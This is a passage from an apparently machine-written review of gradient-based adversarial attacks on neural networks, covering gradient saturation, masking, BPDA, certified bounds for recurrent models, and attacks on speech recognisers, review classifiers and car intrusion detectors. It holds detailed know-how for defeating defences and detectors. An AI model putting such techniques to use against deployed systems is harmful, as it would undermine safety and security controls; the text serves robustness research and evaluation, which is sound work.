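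Finally, some attacks minimise the size of the perturbation plus a constant $c$ times a loss, so the loss gradient, scaled by $c$, must outweigh the size penalty. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* reports an average cross-entropy gradient of $2^{-20}$ at the original image and $2^{-1}$ at the nearest adversarial example. A constant large enough to start the search is therefore about half a million times too large near the end. The loss function can explain the tiny starting gradient, but recurrence can't, because the networks in that experiment were convolutional.

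### A confident model can lose its gradient at the output

A classifier computes a score for each label, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. The usual training loss, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the correct label's probability $p$. With two labels, let $m$ be the correct label's lead, its logit minus the other one. Then

$$L = \log(1+e^{-m}), \qquad \left|\frac{\partial L}{\partial m}\right| = \frac{1}{1+e^{m}} = 1-p.$$

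At a lead of 5 the derivative is 0.007, and at a lead of 20 it is $2 \times 10^{-9}$. A program that computes it as $1-p$ in single precision gets exactly zero once the lead passes about 17, because $p$ rounds to 1.

This factor multiplies the gradient before it reaches the recurrent layer, so every frame's gradient shrinks by the same proportion. Gong and Poellabauer's plot instead shows the uneven pattern that recurrence produces. The two effects can compound, though. If a recurrent layer halves the gradient at every step, a gradient that starts at $2 \times 10^{-9}$ rounds to zero about 29 steps sooner than one that starts at 1.

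A loss on the logits, such as the wrong label's logit minus the correct one's, avoids saturation because its slope with respect to the logits is the same however confident the model is. With two labels, switching to this loss multiplies every entry of the input gradient by the same positive number, so it helps FGSM only where rounding had corrupted the gradient. It doesn't restore gradient lost in the recurrent layer.

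Defensive distillation is the classic case. In *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) trained a network with its logits divided by a constant $T$, the temperature. They used its output probabilities as labels to train a second network at the same temperature, then ran the second network at $T = 1$. On one network, the attack success rate fell from 95% to below 0.5%, which they attributed to the gradients shrinking by a factor of $10^{30}$.

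*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* traced the effect to the size of the logits. A network trained at $T = 100$ learns to make its logits about 100 times larger to compensate for their being divided by $T$. Their absolute values added up to 482 on average, compared with 5.8 without distillation. At $T = 1$, the softmax then gives the wrong labels so little probability that their probabilities and the gradient usually round to zero in 32-bit arithmetic.

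Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, divided the logits by $T$ again before computing the gradient and made two other small changes to JSMA. The modified attack produced their chosen label on 96.4% of handwritten digits while changing 4.7% of the pixels. The attacks in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* used a loss on the logits and succeeded on every image, and distillation barely increased the perturbations they needed. *Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017) accepted that attackers could evade the original defence and proposed a variant.

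Restoring the gradient did not make every attack succeed, however. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* reports that FGSM still failed on distilled networks after division by $T$, but could not explain why. The original JSMA also failed, even though it works on logits and so was never affected by saturation. It gives the logit of a label with no chance of being predicted as much importance as the logit of a plausible alternative, and distillation magnifies this error.

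Saturation can occur without a deliberate defence. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) found zero gradients in two image classifiers that were trained on voting data and often gave one of two labels a probability of exactly 1. It overcame the problem with a modified loss based on ratios of logit differences.

In *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025) rescaled the logits in every round of PGD to keep the gradient large relative to rounding error. Changing only the loss in this way reduced one CIFAR-10 defence's accuracy under attack from 79.12% to 40.12%. Accuracy fell by 0.6 to 3.2 percentage points for the other fourteen models in the comparison, so severe saturation was the exception. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of rounding error, because rescaling the logits also changes how much weight the loss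 gives to each wrong label.

### Forgetting and masking

Even with a loss on the logits and enough numerical precision, the gradient for early inputs can be tiny for two reasons. The model may have forgotten those inputs, or there may be gradient masking, where the output is flat only near the starting point and a larger change within the budget would succeed.

The mean-value inequality separates them. Let $F(x)$ be the correct label's lead over another label, and let the attacker change only step $i$, by $\delta$ with $\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon$. Adding up the small changes in $F$ along the straight line from $x$ to $x+\delta$ gives

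$$|F(x+\delta)-F(x)| \;\le\; \varepsilon \max_{0\le\tau\le1}\left\|\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}(x+\tau\delta)\right\|,$$

where the norm on the derivative has to match the norm of the budget. The derivative contains the product of step Jacobians, evaluated all along the line and not just at $x$. If the right-hand side stays below $F(x)$ for every allowed $\delta$, no change to step $i$ within the budget can make that other label win. If the product is small only at $x$, the inequality rules out very little.

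Two single-neuron models of the form $s_t = \tanh(w s_{t-1} + x_t)$ illustrate the difference. Both start at $s_0 = 0$ and read 21 inputs: 0.5, then nineteen zeros, then 0.3. The label is the sign of the final state. The attacker may change only the first input, by at most 0.6.

| | Forgetful neuron, $w = 0.5$ | Latched neuron, $w = 2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Final state | 0.29 | 0.98 |
| Derivative with respect to the first input | $6 \times 10^{-7}$ | $2 \times 10^{-15}$ |
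| Largest derivative within the budget | below $10^{-6}$ | about $10^{6}$ |
| Final state after lowering the first input by 0.6 | 0.29 | −0.92 |

The neuron with the smaller gradient is the vulnerable one. In the forgetful neuron, which has the larger gradient, each step passes on at most half of any difference, so changing the first input by 0.6 moves the final state by less than $10^{-6}$. No attack on that input can succeed, whatever loss or numerical precision the attacker uses.

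When the latched neuron's first input falls below zero, the state settles near the negative attractor instead of the positive one. When that input is close to zero, each step nearly doubles a small difference, so the derivative rises to about a million before falling again.

FGSM would still fool the latched neuron here, because the derivative has the right sign and single precision can represent it. A single L2 step of the same size would fail because it would change almost only the last two inputs, where 0.6 isn't enough to reverse the state. With about 60 time steps instead of 21, the derivative would round to zero in single precision, and FGSM would no longer change the first input.

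A trained recurrent model can contain both kinds of unit, and a plot of its input gradient can't distinguish them. Gong and Poellabauer's plot therefore shows that the gradient vanished, but not whether an early change within the budget could have altered the label.

### Obfuscated gradients

Long chains of computation have also masked gradients in image defences. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a machine-learning conference. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, the paper's term for gradient masking that follows from a defence's design. Its attacks broke six of the seven completely and one partially.

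"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" distinguishes three kinds of obfuscated gradients. Shattered gradients are missing or wrong because the defence contains an operation with no derivative or is numerically unstable. Stochastic gradients vary because of randomness in the defence. Vanishing and exploding gradients typically come from defences that run a network repeatedly, feeding each output into the next run. Such a defence is equivalent to a very deep network when unrolled, much like a recurrent model on a long sequence.

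PixelDefend, which belongs to the third kind, uses a generative model to move an image towards more probable pixel values before classifying it. Its designers dismissed attacks that differentiate through the whole system, partly because they expected the gradient to vanish, and claimed 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a max-norm budget of 0.031. Athalye and colleagues reduced accuracy to 9% by running the real defence on the forward pass and approximating its gradient.

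This technique is called Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). It computes the true output on the forward pass, but on the backward pass it replaces the troublesome part with a similar function that has a usable derivative. If that part only cleans up the image, so that $g(x) \approx x$, the replacement can be the identity function, whose derivative is 1. The approximation makes each step slightly wrong, so the attack may need more steps.

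Keeping the real model in the forward pass mattered. When Athalye and colleagues used the approximation in both directions, the attack on PixelDefend failed completely, and the attack on another defence became many times weaker. An attacker who crafts examples on a substitute model also replaces both passes, which is a reason for caution about substitutes.

Their own remedy for vanishing gradients is reparameterisation. Suppose the defence transforms the input $x$ with a long optimisation loop $g$ and then classifies $g(x)$ with a model $f$. The attacker looks for a differentiable function $h$ whose outputs the loop leaves unchanged, so that $g(h(z)) = h(z)$, and searches over $z$. The attacker can then compute the gradient through $f(h(z))$, which avoids the loop.

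"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" reports two attacks on Defense-GAN, which replaces each image with the closest one it can find among its generator's possible outputs. The first attack found adversarial images among those outputs. A perfect search would have returned them unchanged, but Defense-GAN's search is imperfect and altered them enough to spoil the attack. The second attack used BPDA, which substitutes an approximate gradient for the defence's own, and succeeded only 45% of the time.

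Reparameterisation has no obvious counterpart in an ordinary recurrent classifier, whose loop reads the sequence rather than cleaning it. BPDA carries over more easily. An attacker could run the recurrent model forward as usual and replace each step Jacobian with the identity in the backward pass. This would give the first input a derivative of ordinary size and the correct sign in both the latched and the forgetful neuron, but the attack on the forgetful neuron would still fail.

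Units in spiking neural networks send all-or-nothing pulses over time. A pulse has no useful derivative, so training uses a smooth stand-in. *Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks with Sparse Connectivity* (2025) warns that reusing the training stand-in for an attack can make a network look safer than it is, so it attacks each network with several stand-ins.

### Warning signs

Athalye and colleagues list five results that should make a researcher suspect masking:

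- A one-step attack beats an iterative one.
- A black-box attack beats a white-box one.
- An attack with an unlimited budget succeeds less than 100% of the time.
- Random sampling within the budget finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack misses.
- A larger budget doesn't raise the success rate.

*Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (2021) adds that more iterations should strengthen an attack and that a white-box attack should beat transfer from a similar substitute. Against thermometer encoding, a defence that turns each pixel value into a row of zeros and ones, the transfer attack was stronger. The model's accuracy was 80% under the designers' white-box attack but 67% under examples transferred from another model. Athalye and colleagues reduced it to 30% with BPDA.

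Transfer can therefore serve as a diagnostic for recurrent models as well as an attack. If examples from a convolutional substitute fool the target more often than a well-run direct attack with the same budget, the target was vulnerable and its gradient masked the vulnerability. The reverse result is weaker evidence against masking. *Fluently Lying* (2026) argues against masking in an object detector because transferred examples had no effect, while white-box attacks were powerful and kept improving with more steps. The steady improvement is good evidence, but the transfer could also have failed because the substitute was poorly chosen.

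In *Indicators of Attack Failure*, Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021) turned such signs into six automatic checks and tested them on image, audio and malware models. The checks flag an input gradient of exactly zero, a loss that jumps around under tiny random changes, and an attack whose loss is still improving when it stops. They also flag programs that discard a successful example, examples that fool a substitute but not the target, and attacks that fail even with no budget limit. Pintor and colleagues caution that a model can pass all six checks and still be vulnerable to a stronger attack.

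Two of these checks need adapting for sequences. The zero-gradient check measures the norm of the whole input gradient, so a recurrent model passes even if only the last frame has a usable gradient. The unlimited attack can succeed by changing only the end of the clip. To test early inputs, the researcher can apply both checks to the early segment alone.

### Testing the early part of a sequence

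A simple test replaces the early segment with the corresponding segment from an example of another class and compares the logits. If they hardly change over many such swaps, the model probably retains little of that segment, since a swap is usually a far larger change than the budget allows. If they do change, the early segment matters, but the researcher still has to check whether a change within the budget is enough. Logits are better than probabilities here because a saturated softmax can hide a real change.

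Finite differences can test smaller changes. The researcher shifts one block of inputs by $h$ along a chosen direction $v$, runs the model on both sides, and computes

$$\frac{F(x+hv)-F(x-hv)}{2h}.$$

A finite difference with a very small $h$ checks whether backpropagation computed the gradient correctly. With $h$ close to the budget, it can reveal a change in the output that the gradient does not predict. For the latched neuron, lowering the first input by 0.6 gives an average slope of about 3, while the derivative is $2 \times 10^{-15}$. Testing each of 96,000 samples separately would take 192,000 runs of the model, so shifting whole frames or longer blocks is more practical.

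Gradient-free attacks automate the search. One such attack, SPSA (simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation), shifts all the inputs at once in random directions and estimates a gradient from how the loss changes. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) compared it with PGD on various kernel methods and small neural networks. SPSA was weaker than PGD on every model except one classifier with a Laplace kernel, and the paper concludes that only this model had masked gradients.

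That conclusion is a little too strong. Those experiments used shifts of at most 0.001, which would also be too small to reveal the latched neuron's weakness. A gradient-free method has to take steps large enough to leave the flat region. On a recurrent model, it should also shift the early segment separately, or the effect of the last few frames will hide the effect of everything before them.

*Auto-ART* (2026), a literature review with an automated testing tool, describes work on gradient masking as still evolving and finds no unified testing procedure for deterministic, random, multimodal and agentic systems. In one of its recent examples, defences clean an image with a diffusion model, which removes noise over many passes. Attacks had used incorrect gradients through those passes, so the defences had looked stronger than they were.

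### Certified bounds for recurrent models

All of these tests examine a limited number of changes. A certified bound covers every change within the budget, so gradient masking can't invalidate it. Robustness scores based on sampled gradients lack this guarantee. *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (2018) showed that masking can make one such score, CLEVER, overestimate how large a perturbation must be to fool a model, so the score isn't a true lower bound.

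Ko, Lyu and colleagues (2019), in *POPQORN*, introduced what they believe to be the first certified bounds for simple recurrent networks, LSTMs and GRUs. Their method works out the range that each sum inside a tanh can take within the budget, and encloses the tanh between two straight lines over that range. It then starts at the output and substitutes these lines one time step at a time, using the upper or lower line according to the sign of the weight in front. LSTM gates multiply two non-linear quantities, so there the method uses planes in place of lines. The result is an upper bound that is linear in the inputs:

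$$F_j(x) \le b + \sum_{t=1}^{n} a_t^\top x_t .$$

Here $F_j$ is one of the model's outputs. Changing step $t$ by up to $\varepsilon_t$ in the max norm can raise the right-hand side by at most $\varepsilon_t\|a_t\|_1$, where $\|a_t\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients in $a_t$. A lower bound works the same way. If the correct label's lower bound exceeds every other label's upper bound, no attack within these limits can succeed.

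Ko and colleagues note that the budget may differ between frames. Setting it to zero for the late frames bounds what an attacker could achieve by changing only the early ones, which a vanishing gradient leaves uncertain. In text, varying the budget between words makes it possible to certify a model against changes to a single word.

The lines never fit the curve exactly, and the error carries over from each step to the next, so the bounds can become too loose to prove anything. *Scalable Polyhedral Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020) uses linear programming to compute tighter planes for LSTM gates and adapts them to the property to be proved. *STR-Cert* (2024) reuses those bounds for the LSTM layers of systems that read text in images.

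Lin and Hong (2026), in *Robustness Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Abstraction Refinement*, split the ranges into smaller pieces, where straight lines fit better. Splitting at every time step would produce far too many combinations, so they split only at the steps that contribute most to the result. On image and pen-stroke benchmarks, splitting certified more inputs than the same approach without it, but took more computation. When certification fails, either the model is vulnerable or the bounds are too loose, and loose bounds become a more likely explanation as sequences get longer.

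## Do direct attacks on recurrent models fail in practice?

Direct attacks on recurrent models usually succeed. White-box attacks have fooled recurrent models that read film reviews, speech and the data traffic inside cars, in two cases on every input tested. But these attacks were easier than a direct attack on Gong and Poellabauer's six-second clips would be. In most cases the gradient had a short path from the loss to the attacked inputs, and in one case the recurrent layer took only nine steps.

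| Target | Recurrent steps | What the loss depends on | Short path from early inputs? | Strongest direct result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review LSTM (2016) | 71 words on average | Average over all words | Yes | Every training review mislabelled |
| DeepSpeech, a speech recogniser (2018) | 50 per second | An output at every frame | Yes, to the output at the same frame | Chosen phrase every time |
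| Transducer speech recogniser (2021) | One per piece of text, none per audio frame | The whole transcript | Yes, the audio layers aren't recurrent | Chosen transcript for up to 47% of recordings |
| Speech-emotion LSTM (2024) | 9 | Final output of the LSTM | Fairly short, at most nine steps | Accuracy cut from about 90% to 1–2% |
| Car-traffic predictors (2025) | 39 packets | Gap between predicted and actual packet | Not needed, the attack changes the newest packet | Detection performance cut by up to 60% |

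### Swapping words in film reviews

Papernot and colleagues, whose 2016 paper first applied unrolling to attacks, trained an LSTM to label film reviews as positive or negative. The model represents each word by an embedding, a list of 128 numbers, and averages the LSTM's outputs over all the words before choosing a label. This averaging, called mean pooling, gives even the first word a short path to the loss.

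Each change replaces a word with another from the model's dictionary of 10,000. The attack picks a word in the review. Let $x_i$ be its embedding and $J_i$ the derivative of the current label's logit with respect to that embedding. The attack then searches the dictionary $D$ for the replacement

$$w = \arg\min_{z \in D} \big\| \operatorname{sign}(x_i - z) - \operatorname{sign}(J_i) \big\|.$$

A good replacement word has a smaller value than the original in coordinates where $J_i$ is positive and a larger value where it is negative, since both changes lower the logit. The attack swaps in the word that meets this condition in the most coordinates, runs the model again, and goes on to another word if the label hasn't changed.

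Like FGSM, this rule uses the sign of the gradient and not its size. It also doesn't rank words by gradient size, so it has no built-in preference for the end of the review. But it doesn't account for how far each coordinate moves, so a replacement word can match many signs and still be far from the original. The method therefore has no perturbation budget in the usual sense.

The attack made the model mislabel all 2,000 training reviews, which averaged 71.06 words, by changing an average of 9.18 words in each. In one example, it replaced the first word of "I wouldn't rent this one even on dollar rental night" with "Excellent", and the label flipped to positive. The attack tends to insert strongly positive words like this. A reader would still recognize the ungrammatical result as a negative review, but it's less clear that they would when the attack changes nine words.

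The model had trained on these reviews and labelled all of them correctly before the attack. On 500 test reviews its accuracy was 78.21%, so it had overfitted badly. Papernot and colleagues give no attack success rate for the test reviews. The experiment shows that a gradient-based attack can fool an LSTM with mean pooling, but fooling a model that generalised better might have taken more changes.

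Papernot and colleagues also attacked a simple recurrent model that produces an output at every step. They trained it on 100 synthetic sequences of ten steps, in which each output depended on the input one or two steps earlier. They changed the inputs at steps 4 and 6 to alter chosen outputs at steps 5 and 8, so the gradient had to cross at most two recurrent steps. They present this only as an example and don't report a success rate.

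### Making a recogniser hear a chosen phrase

A speech recogniser is a harder target because the attacker has to control a whole sentence. Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Audio Adversarial Examples*, attacked Mozilla's version of DeepSpeech, which cuts a recording into 50 frames a second and passes them through an LSTM. At each frame, the model gives a probability to every letter, the space and a special blank symbol. To produce the text, the program merges repeated characters and then deletes the blanks, so "a, a, b, blank, blank, b" becomes "abb".

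Many spellings reduce to the same phrase. The training loss, called connectionist temporal classification or CTC, adds up the probabilities of all of them:

$$L_{\text{CTC}}(x, p) = -\log \sum_{\pi \in \Pi(p)} \; \prod_{i} y^{i}_{\pi_i}.$$

Here $p$ is the phrase, $\Pi(p)$ is the set of spellings that reduce to it, and $y^i_{\pi_i}$ is the probability at frame $i$ of $\pi_i$, the $i$th character of spelling $\pi$. Every frame contributes a factor to the product, so an attacker who wants a different letter near the start can follow the gradient from the output there, without backpropagating through the rest of the recording.

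Carlini and Wagner looked for a perturbation $\delta$ that was quiet and made the model output the target phrase $t$:

$$\text{minimise } \|\delta\|_2^2 + c\, L_{\text{CTC}}(x+\delta, t) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{dB}_x(\delta) \le \tau.$$

The constraint limits the peak loudness of the perturbation relative to the recording, in decibels. Whenever the search found a solution, they lowered the limit, $\tau$, and searched again until they found no more. They computed the gradient back to the raw samples and adjusted the whole recording at once, for up to 5,000 iterations. They used the Adam optimiser, which divides each step by a running estimate of the gradient's size, so it works better with small gradients than plain gradient descent does.

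The experiment used 100 recordings, with ten randomly chosen wrong phrases as targets for each. All 1,000 attacks produced exactly the target phrase. The average distortion was −31 dB, which means the perturbation's peak was about 2.8% of the recording's peak. Distortion varied widely, with 95% of the perturbations between −15 and −45 dB, or about 18% and 0.6% of the recording's peak.

A second version reduced the average to −38 dB, about 1.3% of the peak. The CTC loss keeps falling as the correct letters become more certain. Carlini and Wagner instead fixed the spelling that the first attack had found and used a loss that stops falling at each frame once the right character is the most likely. They also gave each character its own constant $c$, so that one difficult letter didn't force a louder perturbation everywhere. This version works reliably only with greedy decoding, which takes the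 most likely character at each frame. With beam search, which compares several possible spellings, the output was often close to the target but not identical.

Each extra character in the target phrase required about 0.1 dB more distortion, but longer original recordings were easier to attack, not harder as one might expect from vanishing gradients. A longer recording gives the attacker more frames in which to fit the phrase, and because there is a loss at every frame, the extra length doesn't move the early frames further from the loss.

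### Emotion recognition in nine steps

In *A Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks against Speech Emotion Recognition Models*, Facchinetti, Simonetta and Ntalampiras (2024) report the direct attacks closest to Gong and Poellabauer's task. They trained separate models on German, Italian and English speech, each with five emotions. The models combine convolutional layers with a bidirectional LSTM and take three-second clips as input.

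The recurrent layer, an LSTM, processes a three-second clip as a sequence of nine summaries rather than 48,000 individual samples. Facchinetti and colleagues first converted each clip into a log-Mel spectrogram, a grid of sound energy with 261 time frames and 128 frequency bands. According to their supplement, the model cuts this grid into nine slices, and convolutional layers summarise each slice for the LSTM.

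If each step multiplied the gradient by 0.9, about 39% would remain after nine steps, compared with a ten-millionth after the 150 steps of Gong and Poellabauer's model. The bidirectional layer shortens the gradient's path further.

The table gives the models' accuracy under the most damaging setting of each attack. Facchinetti and colleagues standardised the spectrograms, so a change of 1 is about one standard deviation. BIM, the basic iterative method, is essentially PGD started from the original input. DeepFool repeatedly estimates where the nearest class boundary lies and moves the input towards it. C&W is the attack from *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*.

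| Attack | German | Italian | English | Average change per entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.9% | 87.2% | 91.1% | 0 |
| FGSM | 10.9% | 7.0% | 14.6% | 0.20 to 1.07 |
| BIM | 6.7% | 7.6% | 5.9% | about 0.15 |
| DeepFool | 6.1% | 8.6% | 5.2% | 1.1 to 1.9 |
| C&W | 6.9% | 8.5% | 6.0% | 0.03 to 0.05 |
| JSMA | 1.3% | 2.2% | 1.7% | 0.002 to 0.003 |

All five attacks pushed the model's accuracy below the roughly 20% expected from guessing among five emotions. JSMA was the most effective. Its bias towards the end of a sequence can't build up much over nine steps.

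Two results resemble the usual warning signs of gradient masking. A larger $\varepsilon$ didn't make BIM more successful, and the single-step FGSM beat it on Italian speech. But FGSM had twice BIM's $\varepsilon$ in that comparison, and BIM had already brought accuracy below 8%, which left little apparent robustness for masking to explain.

The attacks changed the spectrogram, whereas Gong and Poellabauer changed the waveform. A real attacker would have to turn the altered spectrogram back into sound, and that conversion isn't exact. Facchinetti and colleagues also say that a listener could usually recognise the attacked audio because it was noticeably quieter.

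### Packets that match the prediction

More recent direct attacks target intrusion detectors in cars. A car's electronic units exchange short packets over a shared network, and a detector raises an alarm when a packet looks abnormal. *Assessing the Resilience of Automotive Intrusion Detection Systems to Adversarial Manipulation* (Longari, Cerracchio and colleagues, 2025) tested LSTM and GRU models that read 39 packets and predict the fortieth. The alarm score rises with the gap between the predicted and actual packet.

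The attacker changes only the malicious packets, using versions of BIM and DeepFool that lower this score. Against the predictors, the attack adjusts the newest packet, which the detector compares directly with its prediction, so the gradient of the score with respect to that packet doesn't have to pass through the recurrent layer. If the packet escapes detection, it becomes part of the window the model uses to predict the next packets.

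When the attacker had full access to the detectors, the attacks reduced performance by up to 60% on the harder of two datasets. Longari and colleagues found that autoencoders, another type of detector, were more resistant. One of these uses LSTM layers to reconstruct all 40 packets in a window. Its loss covers every packet, so each one has a short path here too, but this evidently doesn't guarantee that an attack will succeed.

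Longari and colleagues also describe an attack by Li and colleagues on an LSTM that monitored a car's Ethernet traffic. FGSM and BIM reduced its recall, the share of malicious traffic it caught, to as little as 2%. Retraining the LSTM on adversarial examples brought recall back to almost 98%.

### Why noise before the speech worked better

Sometimes an attacker wants early sound to control how a recogniser transcribes everything after it. In *Exploring Targeted Universal Adversarial Perturbations to End-to-end ASR Models* (2021), Lu, Han and colleagues trained a single four-second burst of noise to make a recogniser give the same wrong transcript for any recording. They either added the noise to the first four seconds of speech or played it before the speech began.

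One of their targets was a recurrent neural network transducer, or RNN-T. Its audio encoder was a Conformer, which combines convolution with attention. Only the decoder, a single LSTM layer that keeps track of the text so far, was recurrent. The table shows how often the transducer produced the chosen transcript on two test sets, one cleaner and one more difficult.

| Chosen transcript | Noise added to the speech | Noise before the speech |
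|---|---|---|
| Empty | 14.7% / 19.0% | 41.2% / 47.4% |
| "thank you" | 1.9% / 2.8% | 35.7% / 37.8% |

Lu and colleagues broke down the results for the empty transcript by recording length. Noise added over the speech became much less successful once the recording lasted longer than the noise. They explain that the transducer keeps transcribing the rest of the speech, which stays clean. Noise played before the speech worked about equally well at every length. They hypothesize that it puts the LSTM decoder into a bad state from which the model can't recover its alignment with the speech.

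Two comparisons support this hypothesis. Four seconds of silence before the speech raised the transducer's word error rate on the cleaner set only from 2.6% to 4.5%, so the delay alone can't explain the failures. A CTC model with the same type of encoder but no LSTM decoder almost never gave the chosen transcript, regardless of how the noise was applied. But the two models also differed in training loss, and Lu and colleagues didn't examine the decoder's states directly.

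The CTC result is consistent with Carlini and Wagner's perfect success rate against DeepSpeech, which also uses CTC, because Lu and colleagues attempted a harder attack. They needed one short noise that worked on every recording, whereas Carlini and Wagner fitted a separate perturbation to each recording and could alter all of it. When Lu and colleagues no longer required a chosen transcript, a single added noise pushed the CTC model's word error rate above 100%, which is possible because extra words count as errors.

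Lu and colleagues also needed no special treatment of the gradient to find the noise, and they report no problem with small gradients once they had tuned the batch size. This is weak evidence about long recurrent layers, because the gradient reaches the audio through the encoder's 16 blocks however long the recording is. The noise was also loud. They allowed it the full range of 16-bit audio, and when they limited it to about 6% of that range, the success rate with the empty transcript fell to between 3% and 4%.

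### Long sequences with a single output at the end

A direct attack is hard when the recurrent chain is long, the loss depends only on the last state, and the attacker can change only the early inputs. The first table includes no attack under all three conditions.

*Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020) claims that the gradient for long-term dependencies in an LSTM cannot vanish, but Gong and Poellabauer's plot contradicts this.

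But a vanished early gradient may not matter much if the attacker can change the whole sequence. In Gong and Poellabauer's plot, the near-zero stretch stops before the last 36,000 samples. Those samples are 2.25 seconds of sound, three quarters of the length of an entire clip in the emotion study, and a direct attack on them alone might have been enough. Gong and Poellabauer's error rates don't show whether it would have been, because they come from examples crafted on the convolutional model.

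An attack can also avoid the long backward pass. *Dynamically Computing Adversarial Perturbations for Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020) computes the perturbation at each step without using future inputs, so it can't depend on a gradient carried back from the end of the sequence. In one example, the attack changed a correct classification with over 95% confidence into a wrong one with over 99%. But such an attack can't account for later inputs.

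Direct attacks sometimes fail, but a vanishing gradient need not be the cause. *Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models* (2026) reports that a gradient attack barely changed a state-space detector's score, and attributes this to the wide margin and the model's smoothing over time. A researcher could isolate the effect of distance from the output by attacking only the first second of a long clip, then only the last second, with the same budget. Repeating both attacks with mean pooling instead of the last state would show how much of the difference comes from the readout.

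## Does a convolutional substitute restore usable gradients?

A convolutional substitute can have a clear gradient for the whole input, but nobody appears to have shown that its gradient for the early part of the input helps against a recurrent target. Gong and Poellabauer proposed using a convolutional substitute because they judged their recurrent speech model's gradient for the early input useless. Examples crafted on the substitute fooled the recurrent model, but Gong and Poellabauer didn't report which part of the perturbation caused the errors.

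### WaveRNN and WaveCNN

Gong and Poellabauer call the recurrent model WaveRNN and the substitute WaveCNN. Both models use the same design for the sixteen layers that process each frame separately. These layers form eight pairs, each made up of a convolutional layer with 32 filters and a max-pooling layer, which halves the length by keeping the larger of every two neighbouring values. The eight pairs reduce a frame's 640 samples to two or three positions, each with 32 values.

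WaveRNN feeds these frame summaries in order into an LSTM with 64 units, and a softmax layer then outputs the label. WaveCNN concatenates the 150 summaries and passes them through six more pairs of convolutional and pooling layers, a fully connected layer and a softmax layer. WaveCNN's gradient was clearly above zero over the whole clip.

WaveRNN's near-zero gradient may still have been usable. The 36,000 samples with a visible gradient make up about 56 frames. If "close to zero" means below 1% of the peak and the gradient shrinks at a steady rate, it loses about 8% per frame, and about five millionths of the peak would remain at the first frame. That is well within the range of single precision, so FGSM could still shift every sample in the clip. This is only a rough estimate, because the gradient in a real LSTM doesn't shrink at a steady rate, but it suggests that a direct attack was worth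 trying.

### The proof leaves out the weights

Gong and Poellabauer also try to prove that the gradient must vanish in a plain tanh layer with a single output at the end. They point out that the derivative of tanh lies between 0 and 1, and conclude that every step Jacobian satisfies

$$0 \le \left\|\frac{\partial s_{j+1}}{\partial s_j}\right\|_2 \le 1.$$

They then multiply the Jacobians for all the steps between an early input and the end of the sequence. They argue that this product goes to zero as the number of steps grows without limit.

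Both parts of this argument are wrong. The step Jacobian is the tanh derivative times $W$, and the bound leaves out $W$. For a single neuron with a recurrent weight of 2 and a new state of 0.5, the tanh derivative is 0.75 and the Jacobian is 1.5.

Even if every factor were at most 1, the product wouldn't have to go to zero. It stays at 1 if every factor is 1. It can also settle at a positive value when every factor is below 1:

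$$\prod_{k=2}^{N}\left(1-\frac{1}{k^2}\right) = \frac{N+1}{2N} \;\longrightarrow\; \frac{1}{2}.$$

The proof needs a single bound below 1 that holds at every step. It would have one if the largest singular value of $W$ were below 1. Even if the limit were correct, it would not show that the gradient vanishes within a 150-frame clip, because a gradient that shrinks slowly can still be usable after that many frames.

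The plotted gradient doesn't depend on the proof. Gong and Poellabauer computed it from a trained model with an LSTM, which the proof doesn't cover. But they haven't shown that the problem is inherent in all recurrent networks. The early gradient might not vanish in another recurrent model, or in the same one trained on another task.

They suggest that the LSTM fails to fix the problem because it "will still forget some input information". This is plausible, but it casts doubt on their remedy, because a gradient from another model can't make the LSTM respond to a sound it has forgotten.

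### Error rates on three tasks

The experiments used IEMOCAP, a collection of 10,039 recorded utterances by five men and five women. Gong and Poellabauer trained separate models to recognise the speaker's gender, to tell sad from angry speech, and to identify which of four people was speaking. They simplified the emotion and speaker tasks so that the models would perform well before the attack. They trained on 75% of the data, validated on 5% and tested on the other 20%, about 2,008 clips for gender, 437 for emotion and 726 for speaker.

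Before the attack, WaveRNN and WaveCNN were about equally accurate. Both scored 88% on gender. WaveRNN scored 84% on emotion and 69% on speaker, and WaveCNN scored 85% and 73%. Gong and Poellabauer then applied FGSM twice, using WaveCNN's gradient both times, and tested the altered clips on both models.

| Task | ε | Error of WaveRNN, the target | Error of WaveCNN, the substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
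| Gender | 0.02 | 12% → 31% | 12% → 25% |
| Emotion | 0.015 | 16% → 48% | 15% → 42.5% |
| Speaker | 0.032 | 31% → 62% | 29% → 44% |

(The starting error of 29% for WaveCNN on the speaker task doesn't quite match the accuracy of 73% given for the same model.)

The perturbations were quiet but audible. On a scale from 0 to 1, a waveform that swings evenly around its midpoint has a peak of 0.5, so a perturbation of strength 0.02 is about 4% of the peak, or −28 dB. That is slightly louder than the −31 dB average in Carlini and Wagner's attack on DeepSpeech.

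In the listening test, the ten listeners identified the speaker's gender correctly for 98% of the adversarial clips and judged all of them to be natural speech. On clips with an equivalent level of white noise, they scored 100% for emotion, gender and naturalness. A third set of clips had been converted to MFCCs and back, without any attack. MFCCs are a compact description of sound that many earlier attacks altered instead of the waveform. The conversion alone distorted the speech so much that listeners identified the gender correctly only 58% of the time and judged 6% of the clips to be natural. This supports attacking the waveform directly, which is a separate contribution from the substitute.

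### A direct attack and random noise are missing

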